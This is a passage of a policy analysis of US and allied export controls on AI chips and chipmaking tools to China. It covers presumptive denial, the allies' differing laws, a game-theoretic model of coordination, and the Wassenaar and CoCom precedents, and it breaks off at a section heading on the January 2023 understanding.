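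To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Applications without these certifications face a presumption of denial. The presumption also applies to sales to Chinese companies' operations in most other countries, and to shipments to China from anywhere but the United States. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, which collects a 25% tariff on them, before going to China.

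The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 15 January with immediate effect and without asking for public comment. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a BIS statement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal. However, an approval does not guarantee delivery. In November 2026 an estimated 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet let them in.

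### Khan's plan of 2021

Khan set out the case for presumptive denial of chipmaking tools in January 2021, before any of the current rules existed. He aimed to keep China dependent on imported advanced chips, so that the United States and its allies could refuse to supply them for dangerous or abusive uses. He also aimed to keep advanced chip production in countries that the United States could rely on in a crisis. He wanted officials to presume denial whenever the buyer was a Chinese fab, and Congress to check that they did.

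Khan arranged the options as a decision tree. Governments would first restrict the tools and materials that China needs to build advanced fabs. If those controls proved politically impossible or did not work, governments would restrict design software and chip designs instead. He thought this was riskier because users can pirate software and the controls would cost American and British firms sales. If either approach kept China dependent on imported chips, governments would control the chips themselves, but only for certain buyers and uses.

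Khan put lithography first among the tools. Each scanner suits a particular range of nodes, so officials can tell fairly easily which scanners to refuse, and a fab that cannot get scanners has no reason to buy the etching and deposition tools that go with them. The United States would also need only the Netherlands and Japan to agree. If the Dutch did not, the United States and Japan could still control other equipment, such as ion implanters, inspection tools and atomic layer etching tools, which remove material a layer of atoms at a time. Khan expected this to work less well because China was closer to making such tools and some of them serve both old and new nodes.

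Khan saw advantages in controlling all chipmaking tools at once if all the necessary countries would join. The United States makes no advanced scanners, so a control on lithography alone would require Dutch and Japanese firms to give up sales while American firms kept theirs. A broad control would spread the losses and stop China from concentrating its subsidies on a single type of machine. Khan thought Chinese leaders might find replacing every tool at once too expensive and go back to importing chips.

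He also compared four cut-offs for the chips whose production the controls would block.

| Refuse tools for chips at or below | Cost of computing on the best chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm | Chinese tool purchases affected (forecast for 2021) | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderate effect at first, since China already had many such fabs |
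| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Strong effect, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Strong effect in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | None | Long-term effect, but perhaps too small |

Moving the cut-off from 16 to 28 nanometres would have affected about seven times as much trade. Chipmakers need immersion DUV scanners at 28 nanometres and often use them at 45. A government that refuses all immersion scanners has therefore in effect chosen a cut-off of at least 28 nanometres, even if it is worried only about 7-nanometre chips.

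Khan argued that governments should control a tool only if every producing country takes part and China cannot make it. They could exempt existing fabs in China owned by American, Taiwanese or South Korean companies that obeyed the controls on chips, but should refuse tools for those companies' new fabs there. He also wanted the producing countries to set up their own forum to align their licensing policies.

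Khan would have allowed most civilian sales of finished chips, a far more permissive approach than the US government has taken since 2022. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while state subsidies for China's own industry were about $15 billion a year. Khan feared that a broad ban on chips would do lasting harm to American chipmakers. He argued that toolmakers would suffer less because the world would still need the same number of chips, and someone else would buy the tools to make them.

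### From three capitals to a countrywide rule

Two months later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it, made much the same recommendation. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) called on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a common policy of presumptive denial for EUV and immersion DUV machines, and for components such as mirrors and light sources. The goal was to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The commissioners also expected the policy to wear down China's existing fabs by making repairs harder.

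They were more cautious than Khan about other tools. They said the government should first find out how well its existing controls were working and whether the Dutch and Japanese would agree on lithography. Like Khan, they warned that sweeping controls on chips could hurt American industry more than they helped. They proposed only that sellers of high-end AI chips certify that the buyer would not use them for abuses such as mass surveillance. They did not expect end-use controls to keep technology from a determined adversary.

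Fedasiuk and Torres, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in April 2026, had seen what China did with the immersion scanners it was still allowed to buy. They want Congress to require a presumption of denial for sales of advanced lithography machines to any buyer in China or another country of concern. Officials would decide which machines count as advanced by measuring what they can do, such as how precisely they align one layer with the next, rather than by the node that the maker or buyer names.

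Fedasiuk and Torres's proposal also covers machines already in China. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site. The proposal would end this servicing for any machine above the performance thresholds, even in unlisted fabs. In December 2025 CNAS had likewise urged the allies to stop servicing immersion scanners in China, and to bring in Germany because of its optics industry and South Korea because of its memory industry.

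Chinese buyers might respond by importing parts through other countries and assembling the machines in China. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that this is a real risk, but think doing so would be much harder than buying a complete scanner. They propose controlling whole machines first and leaving components to later legislation. That order seems questionable, since Chinese engineers have already used second-hand parts to build an EUV prototype and to upgrade older scanners.

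### One scanner under three policies

Suppose a Chinese company runs two fabs, one making 28-nanometre chips for cars and the other making 7-nanometre processors. The company orders an immersion scanner for the 28-nanometre fab from a supplier whose government has export rules like those of the United States.

If the government relies on a list of named buyers, the answer depends on which company signs the order. If the parent is on the list, denial still may not be presumed. When BIS listed SMIC, it presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" for chips at or below 10 nanometres. A scanner that also prints 28-nanometre chips does not fit that description, so officials would review the sale case by case. If an unlisted subsidiary owns the car-chip fab, the list may not apply. A BIS rule of September 2025 would extend the list to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, but BIS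 has suspended it until January 2027 as part of a trade agreement with China.

The rest of the US rules close part of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.4 National security*, the more advanced scanners need a licence for any buyer in China. But the presumption of denial applies to the facility where a company makes advanced chips, and the car-chip fab is a different facility. Officials would judge the order case by case, considering the stated use, the quantity, the buyer's reliability and whether the buyer could get a comparable machine elsewhere. They might approve the sale on condition that the scanner stays at the car-chip fab. The company could later move it to the other fab, or use it to print 7-nanometre chips at the car-chip fab, and officials might not find out without an inspection.

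Under a countrywide presumption of denial, officials would refuse the license regardless of which subsidiary signed or which fab was to receive the scanner, unless the company gave them a strong reason to approve it. The company might sell its advanced fab or accept regular inspections, both of which Khan suggested as safeguards against diversion. If it did neither, the car-chip fab would have to do without the scanner, a loss with no offsetting benefit if the company was telling the truth. Supporters of presumptive denial accept some losses of this kind because officials cannot reliably tell honest buyers from dishonest ones.

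### Diversion, front companies and undercutting

It is uncertain how often Chinese companies divert tools from mature to advanced fabs. In 2021 Khan considered the risk low enough that governments could keep licensing most etching and inspection tools for fabs above 16 nanometres. But BIS has since found that some of the Chinese firms it put on the Entity List in September 2025 had been supplying SMIC with controlled chipmaking tools. A company can also misuse a scanner without moving it, by using multi-patterning to make more advanced chips. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has tested a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones.

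BIS has struggled to arrange inspections of Chinese fabs, which weakens the usual reply that officials can attach conditions to a licence and check that the buyer keeps them. But Applied Materials' unlawful shipments to SMIC are weak evidence for presumptive denial, because a stricter review policy has no effect on a seller that doesn't apply for a licence.

Front companies make a stronger case for a countrywide policy. The strictest US tool controls, from December 2024, apply to just 16 named Chinese entities. CXMT, which leads China's work on high-bandwidth memory, is not on the Entity List and can still buy American tools. Some experts say that industry specialists told BIS which fabs were making Huawei's AI chips, and that BIS did not list them. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that listing a company makes it harder for that company to get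 controlled goods when officials apply the restrictions strictly, but that Chinese firms get around the restrictions by hiding behind other entities. BIS could list more companies faster, and the suspended rule on subsidiaries would help, but BIS would still be responding to companies that already exist, and setting up another costs little. A countrywide presumption of denial removes the advantage of using a Chinese front company, though not of using one in Singapore or Malaysia.

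Supporters also say companies can plan around a default of refusal. Khan argued that case-by-case review could hurt American suppliers nearly as much as refusal, even when most applications succeed, because customers who fear delays or a denial buy from someone else. But a default helps companies plan only if they expect it to last, and BIS dropped its default of refusal for the H200 overnight. A law would be harder to reverse, which is one reason Fedasiuk and Torres want Congress to set the policy.

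A common policy would also stop suppliers in one country from taking the sales that another country refuses. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international export control body for such goods, agree on a list of what to control but often disagree about whom to sell to. Trade figures suggest that suppliers elsewhere have taken sales of chipmaking equipment that the United States refused. Direct American exports of this equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. China's total imports of it rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, with more coming from Japan and the Netherlands. The American figure overstates the loss because it leaves out sales through third countries. The figures also include tools that no ally controls, so a shared review policy would have stopped only some of this trade.

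### Harmless production and Chinese self-supply

The most direct harm from presumptive denial is to fabs that make ordinary chips. This harm could be large, since most of the Chinese tool purchases that Khan expected in 2021 were for chips above 16 nanometres. Fedasiuk and Torres reply that they would restrict only machines capable of advanced production. This protects fabs that can manage with older scanners, but not a 28-nanometre fab that needs an immersion machine, because the same features make that machine useful at 7 nanometres. An exemption for foreign-owned fabs would preserve some harmless production, but Fedasiuk and Torres do not propose one.

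Whether presumptive denial is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how many of China's future AI chips would come from scanners sold for mature fabs. If the scanners already in China can print all the chips that Chinese firms can package and supply with memory, refusing to sell more would achieve little for some years. If those scanners wear out, or if Chinese firms obtain more memory, each additional scanner matters more. A ban on servicing would make refusal more effective by shortening the life of the existing scanners.

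Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy foreign tools have a reason to buy Chinese ones. Reinsch (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that US controls encourage China both to develop its own equipment and to buy from other countries, and that this ultimately weakens American technological leadership. A joint policy prevents China from buying from other countries if all of them take part, but removing that alternative also increases the pressure to develop Chinese tools.

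Supporters reply that China has been working towards self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2014, well before the controls, and that its government now requires companies that build or expand fabs to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese firms. This shows that selling more tools would not persuade China to give up its goal. But fab managers might still choose foreign machines if they could buy them, and presumptive denial takes that choice away. The argument against denial is therefore strongest for tools that Chinese firms can already make fairly well, such as many etching machines, and weakest for EUV, where there is no Chinese machine to buy instead. Khan's rule of controlling only what China cannot make would avoid much of the problem, if governments dropped controls as China caught up. Khan also thought the cost might make China give up hope of replacing every tool, but that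 has not happened.

### Information, leverage and trust between allies

Officials learn from licence applications who wants which machines and what for. If companies expect a refusal, fewer of them apply, as BIS assumed in its estimate for the H200. Officials then learn less about what Chinese fabs are planning, just when those fabs have more reason to look for other suppliers. Governments could recover some of this information by requiring toolmakers to report enquiries from China, much as Khan proposed for sales of AI chips. These reports would not cover orders placed directly with Chinese suppliers.

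The effect on leverage is harder to judge. A government that already refuses nearly everything can no longer threaten to refuse more, but withholding tools may create a different kind of leverage by keeping China dependent on foreign chips. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, discusses restricting tools beyond the leading edge for this reason, while warning of significant costs. McGuire told Congress that China spent $385 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than on oil or any other good. To use that dependence, though, the allies would have to be willing to stop selling chips, which would cost them far more than lost tool sales. The threat would also weaken as China learned to make more of its own chips.

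The United States can offer to relax a presumption of denial in exchange for concessions. Khan suggested offering looser controls in return for cuts in Chinese chip subsidies. The United States has since suspended its rule on subsidiaries in return for a pause in new Chinese export controls. Former US officials object to bargaining over security measures. It also creates a more practical problem for allies, since the Dutch government would have little reason to give up ASML's sales for a policy that Washington might relax in its next trade deal.

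The allies also have trouble checking one another's actions. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reached an informal understanding on chipmaking tools in January 2023 but never published its details. Japan requires licences for 23 types of equipment, but its government may still grant them. US rules reflect this problem by exempting certain tool exports from another country only if that country controls the same items and "applies the same license review policy". Some countries are separately exempted by name. Fedasiuk and Torres want a binding, public agreement.

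Publishing the policy would help, but the allies would also need to see each other's licensing decisions to know how strictly each applied it. Governments are reluctant to release these decisions because they contain companies' commercial secrets. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's records on applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The records included approved sales to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all of which the US government has tied to the Chinese military.

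## What coordinated licensing would require of each government

### When a rival supplier fills the order

If the United States refuses to license an etching tool for a Chinese fab and Tokyo Electron sells the fab a similar one, an American company loses a sale and the fab is barely affected. US officials knew this when they issued their October 2022 rules. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) quotes one who told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". A government can succeed alone only where its firms have no foreign competitor, as the Dutch government can with EUV machines.

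The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. States A and B make interchangeable tools. Each state's points combine its profits from Chinese sales with the security it gains if China goes without the tools. If both sell, they share the market and get 3 points each. If only one sells, it also takes most of the other's orders and gets 5 points. The state that refused gets 0, because China has the tools anyway. If both refuse, they lose the sales but each gains security worth 4 points.

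| Illustrative points | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 5 |
| A sells | A 5, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

Both states prefer joint refusal to joint selling, but they face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by selling whether B refuses (5 points rather than 4) or sells (3 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both sell.

Suppose instead that joint refusal is worth 6 points to each state. Neither then gains by selling, but neither wants to refuse alone, so each needs to be confident that the other will refuse too. If joint refusal is worth 6 to A but only 4 to B, B will sell unless A can impose a penalty, or offer compensation, worth more than 1 point. The United States is roughly in A's position, since it has pushed for stricter controls than the Dutch and Japanese governments wanted. Its use of US law against allied firms works as such a penalty.

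Time also matters. Suppose the states choose again every year, and that once one of them breaks the agreement, both sell from then on. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's points relative to this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 4 points every year, while breaking it brings 5 points once and 3 a year afterwards. A state that values joint refusal at 4 will therefore keep to it if

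4 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + 3d / (1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. If the other state takes two years to notice the sales, the cheat collects 5 points twice, and d must be at least 0.71. Quick detection can therefore hold together an agreement that would otherwise fail. Fear that Washington will trade the controls away has the opposite effect, because it lowers d.

The benefit of joint refusal also shrinks as Chinese toolmakers improve. Once that benefit falls below 3 points, both states do better by selling, even if neither cheats. Chinese retaliation, which is not included in the table, would make refusal less attractive for every tool.

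### The parts of a joint regime

A Chinese buyer refused in one country can apply in another, order parts instead of a machine, or use a different company name. To prevent this, the allies need a common list of controlled items and technical thresholds that covers components as well as finished tools. Gaps matter even between EU members. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* cites a warning from Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, that goods can move freely from a member state that controls them to one that does not, and leave the EU from there.

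The allies also need common rules on buyers and uses. If the United States puts a fab on its Entity List but Japan does not restrict it, the fab can order from Japan. Review policies have to match too, because governments with identical rules about who needs a licence may still reach different decisions on the same application. Allen and Goldston cite a July 2023 Reuters report that Japan, unlike the United States, would not apply a presumption of denial to its new tool controls.

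Servicing needs its own rule because a repair may involve no controlled goods. Since October 2022, US citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when they work only with foreign equipment. Kevin Wolf, a former US Commerce Department official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the trilateral understanding put no such limit on Dutch or Japanese citizens and included no controls aimed at China's own production of chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers could therefore still buy from Dutch and Japanese firms the kinds of products that American firms were barred from selling them.

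Firms can also avoid export controls by moving production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals used in chipmaking. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. Chipmaking tools are harder to relocate than chemicals, but the Dutch firm ASM International already does much of its manufacturing in Singapore.

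Officials in each country need the same information about buyers to apply the same rules. The United States has the largest intelligence services among these countries, and it has used them to persuade allies as well as to catch violators. In 2019, US officials reportedly persuaded the Netherlands to limit EUV exports by showing its leaders classified reports on the dangers of selling the machines to China. Governments in a joint regime would have to share such material routinely, along with what toolmakers' engineers learn inside Chinese fabs.

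Governments would also have to tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that no other supplier unknowingly fills the order. EU members already do this. Before approving an export, a member state must check whether another has refused an essentially identical one and, if so, consult it. It can still approve the sale, but must explain why. Extending this rule to the United States and Japan would help governments notice undercutting sooner, but would not forbid it.

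Licensing and enforcement take staff and money. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office in 2025. Even so, the head of BIS said in March 2024 that his staff relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008. Small fines also weaken enforcement. In November 2024, BIS fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000, about 3% of the shipments' value, for sending wafers to a Chinese company on the US Entity List.

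Finally, the allies need to be able to change the rules quickly, because a delay by any one of them gives Chinese fabs time to stock up. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced new tool controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese customs data show $5 billion of chipmaking equipment imports in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

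### What each ally's law allows

Allen and Goldston divide export controls into controls on listed items, named buyers, uses, and services such as repair or technical advice. They found in March 2025 that American allies could generally control chipmaking tools by listing them, but had much less power over buyers, uses and services. The table follows their comparison, updated for later changes in the EU and Taiwan. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

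| Government | Listed items | Named buyers | Uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Common list binding on all members, with more chipmaking tools since 2025 | Only through sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Netherlands | EU list and its own list of chipmaking tools | Only through EU sanctions | As for the EU | As for the EU |
| Germany | EU list and its own list, including some etching and inspection tools | Only through EU sanctions | As for the EU | As for the EU |
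| Japan | International lists and its own additions, including 23 types of tool | Mainly firms linked to WMD | WMD and some military uses | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists and, since 2024, potentially items agreed by smaller groups | Those under UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | List based on the EU's, with 12 categories of tool restricted for China | Its own entity list, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | WMD | None in export law |

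None of these governments has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

#### The European Union, the Netherlands and Germany

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Member states must require a licence for everything on the regulation's common list, but each decides the applications it receives and could in principle approve them all. The European Commission, the EU's executive, does not process applications or prosecute violators. To restrict a named Chinese company, the EU has to impose sanctions, which every member government must support.

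When Allen and Goldston wrote, the common list contained only items agreed in international export control bodies. In 2025 the Commission added items that EU governments supported but Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The list now covers EUV lithography machines, EUV masks, and dry etching and deposition equipment, according to a summary on the legal website Mondaq. A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* says the update added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers, among other things.

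The European Commission can make these changes without new legislation because EU governments, as Wassenaar members, have committed to controlling the additional items uniformly. The Commission received this power in September 2021 and sought another five years of it in *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026). Van Gerven (2025), in *EU centralizes export controls, easing pressure on Dutch tech firms*, argues that the common list shields individual countries from outside pressure. The list may help when governments decide which items to include, but the Dutch government still decides whether ASML gets each licence, so Washington and Beijing still have reason to lobby it.

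Member states can control further items on their own, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control chipmaking tools. Its national list now covers lithography, deposition, etching and measurement equipment, and related software and technology (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Other member states may also require licences for items on the Dutch list, which would narrow the gap Dombrovskis described.

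Dutch rules do not single out China. In April 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, called the policy "country-neutral" and said officials considered in each case the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. Because officials already consider the destination, the government could probably refuse most applications to export to China without changing the law. A published presumption of denial for China would be a clearer break with this policy, and companies might challenge refusals that did not address the facts of their case.

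The Netherlands has less power over unlisted goods and services. EU members may require a licence whenever an exporter has grounds to suspect that an unlisted item is for a weapons-related use, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) records that neither the Netherlands nor Germany has adopted this rule. The extra Dutch rule on technical assistance covers only chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, so it would not normally apply to an engineer who repairs a scanner at a fab making AI processors. The Dutch government can still hinder repairs by refusing licences for listed parts, software or technical data. Allen and Goldston cite a report that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines and supply spare parts in China.

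Germany matters because its companies make the optics and lasers in ASML's machines. German law allows the government to restrict exports on its own to protect essential security interests, foreign relations or public order. In July 2024 it used this power to control more chipmaking equipment, including tools for dry etching and wafer inspection, and it could presumably add lithography components in the same way. But Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the government was reluctant when US officials asked it to block shipments of Zeiss optical components to China. German officials told Allen and Goldston that export controls should in principle apply to all countries, and that restricting one country would require sanctions. In practice, Germany exempts EU members and other allies from its national list, so its system already treats destinations differently.

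#### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licences for goods whose export would threaten international peace and security. The trade ministry used it for its 2023 controls on chipmaking tools and has since extended the list of controlled items. The ministry also keeps a list of foreign buyers, to which it added 42 names in January 2025, but this list is mainly for organisations involved in weapons of mass destruction. Officials told Allen and Goldston that they planned another list for buyers who might divert goods to military use. A Chinese fab that makes AI chips for commercial customers might not qualify for either list. To refuse exports to such a fab because of who the buyer is, Japan would have to define military risk more broadly or create another ground for listing buyers.

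Until August 2024, South Korea could require export licences only for items that the main international control bodies had agreed on. Parliament then amended the Foreign Trade Act to add "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" as a basis for controls. This probably allows the government to adopt a list agreed by a few supplier countries, but as of March 2025 it had not used the change to restrict advanced chip technology. Its list of restricted buyers covers only those under UN sanctions.

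South Korea has a separate law to protect industrial secrets, which requires companies to get the trade ministry's approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies". The US Semiconductor Industry Association reports that the Korean government has often used the law to keep technology from China. The law could help the allies limit the transfer of know-how about high-bandwidth memory. But it exists to protect Korean firms' competitiveness, so it is less suited to stopping them from selling the memory itself.

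Taiwan comes closest to the American model. It does not belong to the main international control bodies but copies their lists. It also treats China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, which makes it the only one of these governments with an explicit China-wide control on tools. In June 2025 it listed Huawei and SMIC, so Taiwanese companies now need a licence to ship controlled goods to either. Before that, Allen and Goldston had found that no ally had publicly put Chinese chip or AI companies on a list of restricted buyers.

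Taiwan's export law does not cover services, but other laws fill part of the gap. Taiwanese chipmakers need approval to invest in Chinese fabs, and people who work on designated core technologies need permission to travel to China. These rules are less useful against remote work. In August 2024 a Taiwanese research institute reported that the Chinese company Bitmain had employed engineers in Taiwan to design controlled AI chips remotely.

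#### How far the existing laws can stretch

Allen and Goldston conclude that the allies already have most or all of the legal powers they need, and that political will and enforcement capacity are the bigger problems. Their best example concerns services, where the United States extended its rules on helping to build weapons of mass destruction to cover advanced chipmaking in China, on the grounds that the chips could support such weapons. EU members have similar rules that they could interpret the same way. Allied officials also told Allen and Goldston that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had previously thought would require new laws.

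The precedent is only partly convincing. European governments agreed in 2022 that Russia was a direct military threat, but they do not agree on what a Chinese fab contributes to weapons, and a court may want more evidence before it treats scanner repair as help with a nuclear programme. Governments also cannot easily create a foreign direct product rule by reinterpreting existing law, and Allen and Goldston accept that some allies may need legislation for that. The allies' present laws are probably sufficient for blocking exports of listed tools made at home, but they provide a weaker basis for refusing exports to particular companies, stopping repairs and controlling what their firms make abroad.

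The EU may get a chance to change its Dual-Use Regulation. The Commission consulted from July to October 2026 on whether the regulation was still fit for purpose, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do the job

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing body for coordinating such controls, has 42 members, including Russia, who decide its control list by consensus. They meet in plenary once a year, and a new item can take up to three years to reach the list. Russia has been vetoing additions since its invasion of Ukraine. The other members cannot easily expel it, because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and Russia would have to agree to its own removal.

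Removing Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement would not be enough to coordinate licensing. Under its founding document, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a common policy of refusing tools to China. Members also decide their own licence applications, so even with a complete common control list, one member could approve a sale that another had refused. Taiwan is not a member, and China has considered joining. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) cites a diplomatic source who said that a Chinese application would be treated like any other and would need the consent of all 42 members. If China joined, it could veto new controls on the tools that Chinese chipmakers want to buy.

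Wassenaar remains useful for technical work. SIPRI, a Stockholm arms and security institute, points out that members discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers there before adopting them nationally. Many governments outside the group, including Singapore's and Israel's, also base their control lists on Wassenaar's. If the allies abandoned it, they could lose these governments' compliance and would have to rewrite domestic laws that refer to its list. Russia is one obstacle to Wassenaar's work, and US policy may be another. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back its officials' contact with foreign governments, which would also hamper any replacement.

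### Parallel lists or a supplier group

Allied governments have already begun to put matching items on their national lists without a new treaty. In September 2024 BIS offered countries with equivalent controls on certain technologies a licence exception, which let American firms export those items to them without individual licences. Eleven countries had adopted or announced similar controls by late 2024, though some did not qualify for all 24 technologies covered. The exception rewards countries for joining, which makes refusal more attractive, as compensation does in the two-state example.

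Governments can set up parallel lists quickly because each government uses its existing law and no outsider can veto them. But the lists mostly determine which items need a licence, and governments can still apply different buyer rules and review policies. Hogan Lovells also notes that European national lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so a tool may need a licence in one country but not in another. The EU's common list reduces these differences within Europe but not between Europe, Japan and the United States.

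A small group of supplier countries, such as the forum Khan proposes, could go further. CSIS describes suggestions for another group, similar to the G7, that would include South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. For chipmaking tools, the core members would be the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, with Germany included for components and South Korea for memory. A few officials could compare licence applications in confidence and agree on changes within weeks. Taiwan's participation would be awkward because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it could adopt the group's rules without formal membership, as it does with Wassenaar's.

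European governments have been wary of a group aimed openly at China because it could damage their trade and investment there. They also want controls that do not disproportionately benefit American firms. SIPRI says country-specific controls could also weaken the existing bodies, whose legitimacy depends on treating all destinations alike. Those bodies still help to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026, SIPRI observed that proposals for alternative bodies had gained little support. The supplier group is probably the best design for controlling chipmaking tools, but it would require the most from governments that do not share the US view of the threat.

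### The record of CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is a Cold War precedent for a supplier group. The United States and its European allies set it up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and Japan joined soon afterwards. CoCom had no treaty, but its members kept common lists and met in Paris to consider exceptions. A government that wanted to let its firms sell a listed item generally needed the consent of all the other members. This consensus rule made sales harder, whereas Wassenaar's is an obstacle to adding new controls. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom's members adopted a policy of granting it no exceptions, which was stricter than presumptive denial.

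CoCom also had trouble with rival suppliers. From 1952 its members restricted more goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more of the Chinese trade and dropped the additional controls in 1957. Other members then did much the same. Because the agreement was informal, the United States could not force Britain to keep it.

CoCom's best-known violation shows how much the group relied on national enforcement. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for submarine propellers, describing them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. A Norwegian company supplied the computer controls. After the sales became public in 1987, Japan tightened its export law under pressure from the United States and other allies, and set up a centre to help companies comply. A modern group would face the same risk if a company misdescribed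 a scanner's buyer or capabilities and officials did not check.

It is hard to say how much CoCom held the Soviet Union back. Soviet computing fell far behind, but central planning also slowed it, and Soviet agents obtained some Western equipment despite the controls. CoCom's history is more useful for showing what kept the members together. They saw the Soviet Union as a common military threat, many depended on American protection, and most traded little with the Soviet bloc. In the early years, the United States could also threaten to cut off aid. Today's allies have far more trade to lose. About half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

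When the Cold War ended, CoCom's members wanted to help Russia gain access to Western technology. The 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They gave up the power to block one another's sales and invited Russia, whose access to technology they had once restricted, to join.

The allies are unlikely to revive CoCom as a whole, but a small group of supplier countries could copy its exceptions procedure. Each government would notify the others before licensing a listed tool for China, and the sale would go ahead only if none of them objected within a fixed time. This would prevent undercutting on listed tools without requiring identical national laws. It would also let Washington veto ASML's sales to China and let the Netherlands veto Applied Materials' sales there, which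 neither government seems ready to accept. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that his country "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act. A mutual veto might be easier for him to defend than an American rule, but the United States would have to let allies block exports it wanted to approve.

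## What the allies have agreed since 2019, and where their rules still differ

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan decide separately which chipmaking tools can be sold to China, and no treaty governs these sales. Their present rules come from seven years of national decisions, many made under American pressure. The allies have generally agreed to control more tools while keeping the right to decide their own firms' licence applications.

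### The Dutch refusal and the first American rules

The earliest of these decisions came in 2019, when the Dutch government stopped granting ASML licences to export EUV machines to China. This needed no new law, because the machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list and ASML needed a licence to export them.

As CSIS explains, the Wassenaar list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The list did not cover immersion machines, because they use light of exactly 193 nanometres and the list's formula for feature size ignores multi-patterning. The Dutch decision therefore blocked ASML's EUV sales to China but left it free to sell immersion machines there.

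The US government issued much broader rules on 7 October 2022, after consulting its allies but without waiting for them to act. According to CSIS, it moved alone because Chinese fabs were buying tools as quickly as they could, and because American officials wanted to show that the United States would itself bear any costs it asked its allies to bear.

The rules set thresholds of 16 nanometres or below for logic chips, 18 nanometres or below for DRAM (working memory), and at least 128 layers for flash storage. American firms needed a licence from BIS to sell any Chinese buyer a tool that was useful only for such chips. For "node-agnostic" tools, which fabs use for both mature and advanced chips, they needed a licence only if the buyer's fab made advanced chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre fabs therefore faced a presumption of denial on both kinds of tool, while its 28-nanometre fabs could still buy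 node-agnostic ones.

Dutch and Japanese firms remained largely free to fill the orders that American firms now had to refuse.

### The understanding of January 2023

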